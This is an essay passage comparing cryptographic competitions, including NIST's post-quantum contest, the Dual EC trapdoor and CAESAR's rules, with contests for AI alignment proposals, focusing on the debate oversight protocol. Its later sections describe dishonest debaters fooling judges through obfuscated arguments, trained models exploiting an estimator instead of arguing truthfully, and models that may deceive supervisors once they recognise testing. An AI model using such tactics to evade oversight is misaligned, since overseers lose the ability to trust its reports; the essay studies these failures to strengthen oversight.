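These interests give more reason to check his interpretation than his counts. He published his data and scripts with the paper, compared his list of first-round breaks with another commentator's, and explained every difference. His rule for doubtful cases also helped Kyber, the selection he has criticised most. But the significance test makes NIST's choices look worse than the data justify, and the speed hypothesis matches complaints he had made for years.

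NIST has argued with Bernstein about other figures but does not appear to have answered this study, and nobody seems to have published a rival count. No documented break since November 2023 changes the totals, which exclude HAWK and the multivariate schemes MAYO and SNOVA because they belonged to the later signature contest. Heiser (2025) called new attacks on MAYO and SNOVA alarming in *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*. A practical attack on structured lattices could change the totals sharply, because most of the 12 lattice schemes that NIST advanced might fail together.

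### How much risk remains after a review

In his survey of competitions, Bernstein gives a simple model of the risk that a winner will fail. He writes *p*(*M*) for the probability that someone publishes a break of a design within *M* months of its proposal, and *p*(∞) for the probability that someone ever will. Suppose an organiser waits 36 months and picks at random from the unbroken designs. A fraction 1 − *p*(36) of all designs survive that long. A fraction *p*(∞) − *p*(36) survive that long but can still be broken. The chance that the winner is breakable is therefore

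(*p*(∞) − *p*(36)) / (1 − *p*(36)).

In Bernstein's example, cryptographers have proposed 1,000 designs. Attackers break 100 of them within 36 months and another 10 by month 180. At least 10 of the 900 designs that survived the first 36 months were therefore breakable all along, so a winner chosen at random from those 900 has at least a 1.1% chance of being breakable. The chance is higher if attackers break others after month 180. Bernstein notes that cryptographers worry about a 2^−64 chance that a user picks a weak key, but do not obviously worry about a chance above 1% that a contest picks a breakable winner.

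The numbers in that example are invented, but the post-quantum pool provides real ones. By the end of 2020, 37 months after the deadline, attackers had broken 31 of the 69 designs. They broke Rainbow and SIKE in 2022, so at least 2 of the 38 survivors, or about 5%, had failed by November 2023. If the review had ended with the first round, after 14 months, the same calculation would give 12 of 48, or 25%. The longer review helped a great deal, although two late failures are too few to give a reliable rate.

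The model assumes that designs fail independently, but the rank-based schemes did not. It also assumes that the public eventually finds every attack an enemy could find, and that contests attract designs no weaker than usual. The hardest quantity to estimate is *p*(∞). In a different model by Daniel Brown, every scheme is breakable given enough time, so *p*(∞) is 1 and the formula implies that the winner is certain to be breakable however long the review lasts. Bernstein objects that Brown's model is hard to test, since its supporters can always say that an unbroken scheme needs more time. His own formula has a related limit, because records of past breaks can set a minimum for *p*(∞) but can't show how far above that minimum it is.

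### Why the fastest survivor may be riskier

Organisers often choose the fastest design that nobody has broken. Judging on speed alone would favour weak designs, because cryptographic systems usually get faster with shorter keys or fewer rounds. RSA with 512-bit numbers, for example, is faster than RSA with 2,048-bit numbers but breakable. Contests therefore set a minimum security level. This removes designs with known weaknesses, but a remaining design may still be fast because it leaves out something that later turns out to matter.

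Bernstein extends his model by splitting the designs into a faster half and a slower half, each with its own failure rates. Suppose the 1,000 designs in his example divide like this:

| | Designs | Broken within 36 months | Survivors | Broken later | Risk for a survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster half | 500 | 75 | 425 | 8 | 1.9% |
| Slower half | 500 | 25 | 475 | 2 | 0.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |

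An organiser who picks the fastest survivor will choose from the slower half only if attackers break every faster entry during the review. Each faster entry has a 15% chance of being broken, so the chance that all five are broken is 0.15^5, or less than 1 in 10,000. The winner's risk of being broken after the review is therefore about 1.9%, compared with 1.1% for a survivor picked at random. Waiting for attacks does not remove this difference, because under these assumptions faster designs also fail more often after the review.

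Those assumptions may be wrong. Bernstein says real data might show that faster designs are no riskier. A fast design can also leave room for a larger security margin. By his estimate, his stream cipher Salsa20 reaches 128-bit security with 8 rounds, using 54 bit operations per bit of message. A user with a limit of 80 operations per bit could run 12 rounds, which take 78, and get 50% more rounds than the cipher seems to need.

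Contests give designers little reason to offer that choice. Bernstein did not want to give Salsa20 more than 20 rounds after seeing NIST pass over Serpent. He also held back versions with fewer rounds at first, because offering 12 as an option might have suggested that he lacked confidence in 12. After others failed to break the shorter versions, those versions made the 20-round cipher look strong. Other designers also learn from past contests, and he thinks this keeps most security margins within a narrow range.

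### The record of the winners

Between them, the seven contests from DES to the lightweight contest have made 23 selections, counting HQC. (Ascon, a cipher for small devices, accounts for two of them because it won both in CAESAR and in the lightweight contest.)

The clearest failure is F-FCSR, one of the eight ciphers in the original eSTREAM portfolio. Researchers showed how to break it very efficiently using 13 megabytes of its output, far less than a stream cipher should be able to produce securely. The organisers removed it five months after selecting it.

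Bernstein's survey mentions no other winner whose design failed so completely, though it does not systematically check each one for attacks. DES was broken by brute force because its key was short, which critics had objected to before it became a standard. Among the CAESAR winners, OCB has come closest to failing. Researchers have broken an older version, OCB2, and a form of OCB3 that uses unusually short nonces (numbers that should never repeat under the same key), but neither was exactly what the designers had submitted to the contest.

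One failure in 23 is about 4%, far below the 36% for designs that passed only the first round of the post-quantum contest. The later rounds probably explain much of that difference, since each gives attackers more time and lets the organiser drop the designs they break. But with so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 22%. Some winners are also very recent, and a full break can take more than a decade to be published, as it did for MD5 and the key exchange behind SIKE. Organisers don't select designs they know to be broken, so every set of winners starts with no known failures.

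These counts also leave out software flaws, which can expose users even when the design is sound. The timing leak in AES was one example, and the cr.yp.to blog's *Bugs happen* (2026) describes another in Kyber. From 2017 until late 2023, every official reference program for Kyber contained divisions whose running time could depend on secret data. In December 2023, Bernstein reported the flaw, known as KyberSlash, and demonstrated an attack that used it. By then NIST had selected Kyber after three rounds of review.

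No study compares the failure rate of competitions with that of other ways of choosing algorithms. Bernstein's study covers a single competition. He writes that he can think of "many more failures" among algorithms chosen without competitions, but he doesn't count them or say how many such algorithms there are. Some of these algorithms failed, including MD5 and Dual EC, while others have held up well, including SHA-2 and Skipjack, both of which NSA designed in private. A fair comparison would need designs of similar age and purpose that analysts had studied equally hard. An obscure algorithm may have no published attacks because nobody has looked for them, so a simple count of known breaks could make the less scrutinised process look safer.

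## Who can bend a competition, and how is that prevented?

MD5 and Dual EC were both chosen without a competition. MD5 failed because attackers got better, whereas somebody probably designed Dual EC to fail. Public cryptanalysis is a weaker defence against sabotage, since a saboteur can choose a weakness that only he can use.

### The trapdoor in Dual EC

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. A generator like Dual EC starts from a short secret number and expands it into a long stream of bits. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys.

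Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve. Adding *s* copies of a point *P* together gives another point, *sP*, which is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from *P* and *sP*. The standard contains two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. In its most common version, a generator with the secret number *s* computes *sQ*, takes the point's first coordinate, drops 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the other 240. It then computes *sP* and uses its first coordinate as the next secret number.

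Whoever chose the two points could have picked a number *d* and made *P* equal to *dQ*. That person can predict the stream as follows:

1. He takes one 240-bit output and tries all 65,536 values of the missing bits. About half of them give a point on the curve, and one of those points is *sQ*.
2. He multiplies each candidate by *d*. For the right one, *d* times *sQ* equals *sP*, which gives him the generator's next secret number.
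3. He computes the output that each candidate would produce next and keeps the one that matches. From then on he knows everything the generator will produce.

Everyone else would have to find *d* from *P* and *Q*, which is the problem nobody can solve.

The NSA supplied both points. It had proposed Dual EC to an American committee on banking standards, and NIST adapted the committee's work into its own guideline, published in 2006. In October 2004, NIST's staff had asked where the points came from, and a contractor told them that the NSA had said not to discuss it. The committee's members knew of the possible trapdoor by 2005. In 2006, researchers showed that the output was measurably biased. Dropping more bits would have removed the bias, but it would also have made the trapdoor impractical, because each extra dropped bit doubles the search in step 1. The NSA said no fix was needed, and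 NIST agreed.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the trapdoor at a major cryptography conference. NIST replied to a magazine column about it that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number, and "no plans to withdraw the algorithm at this time". NIST had revised the guideline in March 2007. According to the research page *Dual EC DRBG*, the trapdoor in the 2006 version was hard to exploit if the user mixed fresh input into the generator, and the revision added a step that removed this obstacle. Tanja Lange noticed the addition in January 2014.

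NIST advised against using Dual EC in September 2013, days after newspapers reported on an NSA programme to influence commercial encryption standards. It withdrew its support in April 2014 (FCW, *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA*, 2014). By then more than 50 NIST-validated products contained the generator, though this doesn't mean many people used it. How easily an attacker could exploit it varied between products.

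### What the reviewers found

NIST asked an outside committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review its procedures, and the committee recruited seven experts to write separate reports. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) collects their findings. Edward Felten of Princeton thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs of deliberate sabotage by either agency. Bart Preneel of KU Leuven called NIST negligent but could not say whether it had been complicit, because he had not seen the original documents.

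They agreed more closely on how NIST had gone wrong. NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist at the time and deferred to the agency that had many. One of its staff told the reviewers that NIST had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Felten also blamed the banking committee's habit of compromise, which he said often leads such committees to accept a harmless-seeming proposal with one determined backer.

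The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, be able to reject the NSA's advice, and use open competitions where appropriate. Lipner wanted NIST to log and resolve every technical objection before issuing a standard. Felten preferred to change the algorithms themselves. NIST could have chosen new points in a public ceremony, or passed the output through a one-way function, which would have hidden *sQ* from everyone. These remedies are stronger than a promise to be careful because they don't require anyone to judge the NSA's motives.

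NIST (2016) set out its revised procedures in NISTIR 7977. NIST promises to answer all comments on draft standards publicly and explain every substantive change to a draft. It will credit other agencies for significant contributions, although the law may prevent it from naming individual NSA employees. Every new algorithm must have a design rationale that explains where its constants came from. Because competitions take so much time and staff, NIST will consider one mainly when experts have not yet agreed on an approach and the candidates need a lot of new cryptanalysis.

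The rule about constants addresses the main fault in Dual EC only if NIST requires an explanation that others can check. The NSA had explained the two points by saying that it generated them in a secure, classified way.

### Would a contest have stopped it?

Dual EC would have been a weak entrant in an open competition. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen describe it in *Dual EC* (2015) as much slower and more biased than the alternatives. It only had to be included in the guideline alongside three other generators, whereas in a contest it would have had to beat them. NIST had proposed two of those three and the NSA the third. An open contest would probably also have drawn entries from outside designers, who would have had a strong incentive to publicise Dual EC's trapdoor. Contests also attract more readers. Preneel observed that NIST publishes too many cryptographic documents for researchers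 to follow, but that they did not neglect the AES and SHA-3 contests.

Outsiders found the flaw in Dual EC, but NIST kept the algorithm anyway. A contest leaves the final decision with the same organiser. An organiser who wants variety might also keep a slow, unusual design as a backup, and Dual EC was the only one of the four generators that used elliptic curves. A contest does add a published comparison, which makes such a decision harder to defend.

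### Private advice to the organiser

The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and staff of the two agencies meet monthly. Under a 1989 agreement, a joint working group reviewed NIST's plans for security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies disagreed, either could refer the matter to cabinet level, and NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. Felten thought this might have amounted to a veto. The 2010 version of the agreement dropped the referral procedure but kept the private review.

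An agency that advises a public contest and wants a weak standard can push for one without planting a flaw. If it secretly knows how to break one of the finalists, it can praise that finalist's speed or raise doubts about its rivals. The published reasons for the choice may then all be true. In the first contest, which produced DES, the NSA went further and helped to shape the winning entry.

In NISTIR 7977, NIST commits to giving all interested parties "essential information" throughout the process, and much of its record is consistent with that commitment. It publishes the candidates, the comments and a report on each round. Vint Cerf of Google, another of the 2014 reviewers, wrote that NIST gave the panel documents it had not requested. Lipner considered the AES and SHA-3 contests examples of best practice.

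However, outsiders may not see all the advice that the NSA gives NIST. NIST told the reviewers in 2014 that some of the NSA's feedback on draft standards was not public. NIST has since promised to acknowledge comments that the NSA makes at their monthly meetings, but it can do so without publishing the full advice. Outsiders can request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, but both agencies normally review documents about their joint work before release and may black out parts of them. Even the reviewers had to wait while the NSA examined its correspondence with NIST.

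In August 2022, a month after NIST selected Kyber, Bernstein announced a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain records of the post-quantum contest, including NIST's dealings with the NSA. A researcher who followed the contest closely could not get these records simply by asking, which counts against the claim of full transparency. The lawsuit is not evidence that the NSA weakened a post-quantum standard. Kyber's designers are named researchers, mostly from outside the US government, and anyone can study their design. But without the records, outsiders cannot rule out that private advice affected NIST's choice among the unbroken candidates.

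An organiser can also influence the result on its own, by changing how it applies its criteria once it knows how the candidates compare. NIST did this, in good faith as far as anyone has shown, when it included memory in its estimate of how hard Kyber-512 is to attack and when it proposed a lower capacity for Keccak. NISTIR 7977 commits NIST to "clear criteria", but does not require it to fix their weights or the way it measures attacks before entries arrive. Fixing them would prevent favouritism but make the evaluation somewhat less accurate, because nobody can foresee every kind of attack the measure will have to cover.

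### Designers who work for someone else

Bernstein points out that if a contest barred intelligence agencies from entering, the NSA could secretly hire consultants to submit designs, and the consultants could deny any connection. Such denials are hard to test. Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's work on DES, said in 1978 that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire", but the agency's internal history records that it gave him a security clearance and worked with him on the cipher.

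A designer's explanation of a design is easier to check than a denial of sabotage, but a saboteur can prepare an explanation in advance. For example, the NSA chose a starting value, or seed, for each of the main elliptic curves that NIST recommends for signatures, and ran it through a hash function to get the curve. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the NSA did not pick the curve directly. But if the agency knew of a secret weakness that affects one curve in a million, it could easily try about a million seeds and publish one that gives a weak curve. Preneel reports that most experts believe these curves have no trapdoor, and researchers know of no class of weak curves large enough for this to work.

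In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) study this kind of sabotage more generally. They find that how hard it is to produce a curve that suits the saboteur depends on what justification the public will accept. If people accept any plausible-looking seed, he can try many of them. Stricter conventions leave him fewer choices, so he is less likely to find a curve with the weakness he wants.

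The NSA has also promoted its own designs openly. In 2013 it published Simon and Speck, two families of block ciphers for small devices, and from 2014 to 2018 it tried to persuade the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt them. National delegations vote on ISO proposals, and this one was not part of a contest. Delegates from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, objected. Some cited Dual EC, and some complained that the NSA had explained too little about its design choices. Supporters could answer that both ciphers were very simple and that years of public analysis had not broken the full versions. One ISO committee rejected the ciphers in 2018, but another approved both for radio tags later that year.

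The objectors never demonstrated a trapdoor. They may have rejected two sound ciphers because of who designed them, much as critics distrusted Skipjack, which turned out to be strong. But a delegate who can't tell a sound design from a sabotaged one loses little by refusing when other ciphers are available. The NSA could have reduced the suspicion by publishing a full design rationale at the start.

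### The rules of CAESAR

When Bernstein announced CAESAR in early 2013, months before the Snowden documents appeared, he already regarded the NSA as an attacker. He hoped that doing as much as possible in public would deter sabotage as well as correct errors.

All designers had to explain their design choices, analyse how a weakness could be hidden in their cipher, and declare that they had not hidden one. The declaration is worth little, since a saboteur would lie. The analysis is more useful because it makes designers list the places where they had a free choice, such as constants and tables, which shows reviewers where to look. A designer who leaves out an obvious hiding place gives reviewers a reason to be suspicious.

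The rules also said that the committee would base its decisions on published analyses. Entrants who disagreed with an analysis had to answer it promptly and in public, and anyone who lobbied committee members in private could expect to be disqualified. NIST, by contrast, is legally required to consult the NSA in private. The ban on private lobbying depended on committee members to report any approach, and it could not cover everyday contact between members and their employers, which included companies and France's cybersecurity agency. Bernstein published the members' names and affiliations, so outsiders could at least see where pressure might come from.

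The committee did not publish its own analyses, and Bernstein uses an imaginary expert to explain why. The expert privately gives five unbroken ciphers chances of 90%, 20%, 10%, 80% and 60% of being secure. These estimates would help the committee choose. But if the expert published them and someone then broke the last cipher, people would complain that he had called it "probably secure", even though his estimate allowed a 40% chance of failure. Bernstein expected good candidates for the committee to decline if they had to face such complaints, and almost everyone he invited accepted.

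This arrangement conflicts with the rule about published analyses, because the published work does not fully explain members' decisions if they use judgements that go beyond it. It also contradicts Lipner's advice to NIST that the public should be able to trace every step of a review. A member who wanted to promote a weak cipher could present his preference as expert intuition, and only the other members could question it.

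Some committee members also had a personal interest in the outcome. Hongjun Wu designed ACORN, he and Preneel designed AEGIS, and Phillip Rogaway co-designed OCB, and all three ciphers won. Bernstein had recruited leading designers, who tend to submit strong ciphers, so their success alone does not suggest favouritism. But without published reasons, outsiders can't check how much the committee's preference for those ciphers owed to their merits. Lipner, who suggested that NIST set up an international advisory panel, thought fairness would require barring its members from NIST's competitions. He expected some of the best cryptographers to prefer competing.

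## Can alignment proposals be submitted and broken like ciphers?

Rules against lobbying and hidden interests could work in any field's contests. Public attack may not transfer so easily, because it depends partly on what ciphers are like. Six conditions account for most of its success:

1. Everyone attacks the same published design, which stays fixed for the length of a round.
2. Designers and attackers agree in advance on what the design must achieve.
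3. A cheap test settles whether an attack works. Anyone can run the attack on SIKE and see whether it recovers the key.
4. Attacks on weakened versions show roughly how close the full design is to failing.
5. The attackers are about as capable as the enemies the design will face in use.
6. A design that fails during review harms nobody, because nobody relies on it yet.

Even ciphers meet these conditions only in part. DES's public critics knew less than the NSA did, no easy test could settle the dispute over Kyber-512, and small versions of a public-key scheme are a poor guide to how long the large ones will resist attack. An alignment proposal could therefore fail to meet one or two of the conditions and still suit a contest.

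### What could someone submit?

People use "alignment proposal" to mean several things. A training method changes what a model tends to do. In the most familiar one, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. An oversight protocol is a set of rules that people use to check the work of an AI system that may know more than they do, often with help from other AI systems. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) similarly distinguishes training that makes honesty a model's best strategy from mechanisms that catch false statements when the model is in use. A research agenda is a plan for finding such training methods or protocols.

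| Condition | Training method | Oversight protocol with a formal claim | Research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public design | Only with the model, data and program included | Yes for the rules, no for the people and models that follow them | No |
| Agreed goal | For narrow behaviours | For the theorem | No |
| Cheap, decisive test | For claims that something never happens | For errors in the proof | No |
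| Informative weakened versions | Doubtful | Doubtful | None exist |
| Attackers as able as the real adversary | Not for models that outclass the reviewers | Less necessary where a proof covers every adversary | Does not apply |
| Harmless failure | Usually, if the model is weak or well contained | Yes on paper | Mostly wasted time |

A training method has no behaviour to test until someone applies it to a model, and it may work on one model and fail on another. So entrants would have to submit the method with a particular model and a narrow claim, for example, that the trained model never reveals a certain password. One counterexample would refute that claim. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model pursues what its users intend.

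Testing a weakened version is less informative for an alignment proposal than for a cipher, where an attack on 7 rounds is a step towards an attack on all 10. A smaller model isn't weaker in every way that matters, but it may well be too weak to deceive its supervisors. A method could pass every test on small models and fail on the first model able to recognise that it is being tested. The method has to withstand that model, and human reviewers can't be sure of anticipating everything it would think of.

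A research agenda can't be a contest entry. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its agenda partly as a list of ingredients it still needs, including a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs for goodness and a way to handle the inputs that real users send. A critic can argue that nobody will find such a function, but has nothing to attack until someone proposes one. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* describes how Pfau's team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides alignment problems into testable components, some of which a contest could accept as entries.

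Oversight protocols with formal claims are the alignment proposals most like ciphers, because they have written rules and theorems that others can check. The best-documented example is AI safety via debate, which researchers proposed in 2018 and have attacked and repaired since.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this zero-sum game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

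Suppose Alice misstates how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. She must also say how many are in the lower half of that range, which fixes her count for the upper half. At least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 40 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch a false claim about a trillion numbers with a little addition and one easy test.

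Irving and colleagues generalised this into a theorem. With perfect players, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. They presented the result as an analogy, because real judges are people and real players have limited computing power. They also listed ways that debate might fail, for example if judges cling to their existing false beliefs. In their one experiment, an automated judge that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two opposing programs chose them.

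As a contest entry, the debate proposal would have had clear rules and a correct theorem. But the theorem did not cover the central claim about lying, and nobody had said how often an honest debater must win for that claim to hold.

### The obfuscated-arguments problem

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, who had helped design the debate game, reported in *Debate update* on tests with human debaters and judges. The dishonest side kept finding tricks, so the researchers kept changing the rules. When debaters dodged questions, the researchers imposed a fixed format. When debaters made vague statements and later chose the most convenient meaning, the researchers let opponents question a copy of the debater that did not know how the argument had continued. They also changed the scoring, because under the old rules a debater who gave 99.99% confidence to a claim that deserved 98% would have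 won 98% of the time.

They had no fix for the last problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no factor below some number *X* and that there is none above it. One of these must be false. To say which, the honest debater would have to locate a factor. Nobody knows a practical way to do that, and dividing the range again doesn't help.

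The prime-counting game avoided this difficulty only because Bob had unlimited computing power and always knew which half was wrong. The 2018 theorem therefore remained true after the attack. It had the same limitation as the security proof for the AES candidate DFC, which was valid but did not cover the method other researchers used.

A judge could learn to distrust claims about factoring, and Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a plausible subclaim that supports the wrong answer, until the argument is long and contains a few errors that neither side can find. If one step in a million is false, a judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. An honest argument can be just as long, and the dishonest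 debater can say that it probably contains an error too, so the judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases.

Irving and others pointed out that honest play in a debate might require too much computation. Years later, Barnes and Christiano showed that ordinary people could exploit this weakness in many debates. The breaks of Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK also followed earlier warnings.

### A repair and its price

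*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. However, the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form people can judge, and one of debate's attractions had been that they wouldn't need to.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to examining one branch at a time but gave the two sides different jobs:

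1. The prover, Alice, answers the question, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely he thinks each answer is to be right.
2. Alice divides the claim under discussion into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability for the whole claim was too high, too low or about right. She gains if his new probabilities are inconsistent with it in the direction she named, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction.
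4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Bob no longer has to find the error. Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can consistently reject the main claim by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 10% chance of being it. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error again in the next round, his figure will be off by about one point, so she gains almost nothing by obfuscating. The proof shows more generally that Bob can choose probabilities that Alice can't reliably tell from the truth.

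An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most *ρε*, for some modest number *ρ*. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps is much less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being the one that fails, the conclusion is certain to fail, so *ρ* is 100.

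Bob can therefore defeat many honest arguments in the same way as dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol rejects arguments it can't assess. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved her original examples. She had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and it was already possible to be safe by ignoring both. Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for this family of methods.

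The repair may also require a lot of computation. The theorem lets Bob use more computation than Alice by a factor that includes 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. This term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. A trained model might need much less than this upper limit, but the limit keeps the two sides' computation comparable only when each step has few subclaims.

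### What the exchange lacked

The history so far resembles a cipher contest: researchers published a design, others found an attack on the full version, and the designers responded with a tweak. The tweak was also flawed. The first version of the 2025 paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others), and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. The corrected version, dated July 2026, adds them to the original three authors. This step most resembles cryptanalysis because specialists could agree on whether the theorem was true.

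They have had more trouble agreeing on tests of the protocol itself. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained copies of a small language model (about a billion parameters) to act as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, rather than learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee that training will find the honest strategy, and that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure.

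That warning is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't amount to a break. The theorem requires a prover that can answer its own subclaims correctly, which a model this small may not be able to do. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts, whereas in the published protocol the estimator gains only what the prover loses. In a cipher contest, people could check against the submission's reference program whether they had attacked the candidate or a variant of it. Debate has no reference version, and nobody is responsible for deciding which departures from the protocol matter.

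Nobody has the job of checking reported attacks either. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed how to make an argument stable by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. If five pieces are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if all five come from the same faulty dataset, they may all be right or wrong together, in which case the vote adds nothing. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, sets out to formalise this problem, which the designers had already listed as open. Its author does not work on debate and posted it because no specialist had checked it. NIST would have shown such a comment to the designers and every rival team.

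There was also no pass mark. Irving thinks experiments since 2020 have been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wants future experiments to test whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability, instead of whether it beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. An entry could fail this standard, as it could fail the minimum security level in a NIST call.

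Even a protocol that passed would be only part of an alignment method. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists other requirements, including good human input and some guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviours. With those and a solution to obfuscated arguments, debate would supply a reward that reflects what people want. The model would also need continued training during use to pursue that reward, and the sketch claims success only where single mistakes are not very harmful. Attackers who studied only the debate rules could miss failures in the other parts, as AES reviewers missed the timing leak.

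### The case for learning by breaking

In the Arbital encyclopedia entry *Show me what you've broken*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky advises people who want to show competence in cryptography or alignment to start by exposing demonstrable flaws in existing solutions. He relies on Schneier's maxim that anyone can design a system they can't break themselves. Yudkowsky has also said that breaking existing ciphers shows who the real experts are, and that people who try to break AI systems may learn something that makes alignment easier.

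The history of debate supports him on this. Researchers learned more about what a debate protocol must do from the failures in 2020 than from the earlier theorem, and they developed the notion of stability while trying to fix those failures. If a call had rewarded attacks on the protocol, researchers might have found the failures sooner.

A reader's comment below the Arbital entry doubts that the advice applies beyond ciphers, and calls it "at best debatable" for alignment. The commenter argues that the most anyone can usually say for a cipher is that nobody has broken it, but that people can say much more in the rest of cryptography and in alignment. The debate theorems, for example, cover every dishonest prover within stated limits. But one of those theorems was false as first published, and even the corrected version leaves out the human judge. Proofs leave attackers with less to check,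 but somebody still has to check the proof and its assumptions.

A more serious difficulty is that alignment researchers often disagree about whether they have found a flaw. One researcher, answering a similar complaint about the field, said that he did try to break his own proposals but did not accept Yudkowsky's diagnoses of what was wrong with them. A cryptographer could test such a criticism by asking the critic to recover a key.

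### Is judging a proposal easier than making one?

The sharpest exchange about the cryptographic comparison took place in the comments on Jan Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He suggested building AI systems just capable enough to do alignment research and having people check their work. This works only if people can judge proposals they could not have produced themselves, which a contest's judges would also need to do.

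John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that selecting proposals that look good also selects for proposals that fool the reader. He thinks work in mathematics and physics is easy to judge because those fields define precisely what they study, while alignment does not yet have precise definitions of its central concepts. Another commenter illustrated the problem with invented numbers. If 2^200 possible proposals look promising to a reviewer and only 2^100 of them are correct, a promising one picked at random has a 2^−100 chance of being correct.

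Paul Christiano replied that the same calculation would also count against human researchers, whose proposals have to look good to their colleagues too. He saw "basically no question" that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one, and that recognising an attack is easier than finding it. Someone else in the thread warned that if judging alignment proposals is no easier than producing them, people with a sound proposal will struggle to convince anyone to use it.

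Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used library of cryptographic software, feared the opposite, that people would be too easily convinced. He guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much work as learning to recognise a good cipher, which included discovering attacks such as differential cryptanalysis. He also pointed out that cryptographers needed decades to turn the vague idea of security into definitions like the indistinguishability game, and that attackers broke the earliest public-key systems in use. He expects alignment to take longer, because its concepts are harder to define and its experiments are harder to run. In the meantime, nearly correct proposals could do harm if they make developers feel safe enough to go ahead.

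The record of the contests supports Christiano's claim that people can usually recognise a successful attack. Castryck and Decru needed an obscure theorem to break SIKE, but anyone with a computer could confirm the result in about an hour. Some attacks are harder to verify, however. Researchers took longer to check the 2026 attack on 7-round AES than Anthropic's model had taken to develop it.

Recognising a good design is much harder. Reviewers studied Rainbow and SIKE for more than four years before anyone broke them in practice, and even for AES, the only evidence of security is a long record of failed attacks. Christiano thinks many of the failures Dai has in mind involved fairly obvious gaps, and that people would have looked for better alternatives if AI labour had made the search easy. There were warnings before Rainbow and SIKE were broken, which fits this view, but researchers also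 find worrying partial results against sound designs.

Dai's estimate is a guess, but the history of DES supports the order of events he describes. Cryptographers spent two decades attacking DES before NIST asked for a replacement, and that was partly how they learned what a good attack looks like. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to distrust the winner of an early alignment contest than to avoid holding one. Even if every entry were broken, the contest could help researchers write better definitions, provided that nobody had already deployed the entries.

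How much easier judging is also depends on the kind of claim. The essay *can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary experimental science and should be able to evaluate alignment experiments fairly well. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because people check it mainly by thinking about it. Contest organizers can ask for experimental claims and theorems, but they have no good way to test whether a theorem's definition of honesty captures what people mean by the word.

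Leike doubts that unaided people could reject every bad proposal, and has more hope in giving them AI assistants that point out flaws. Debate is one method for training such assistants. Before a contest relied on them to judge its entries, it would need to test the assistants with people as the only judges.

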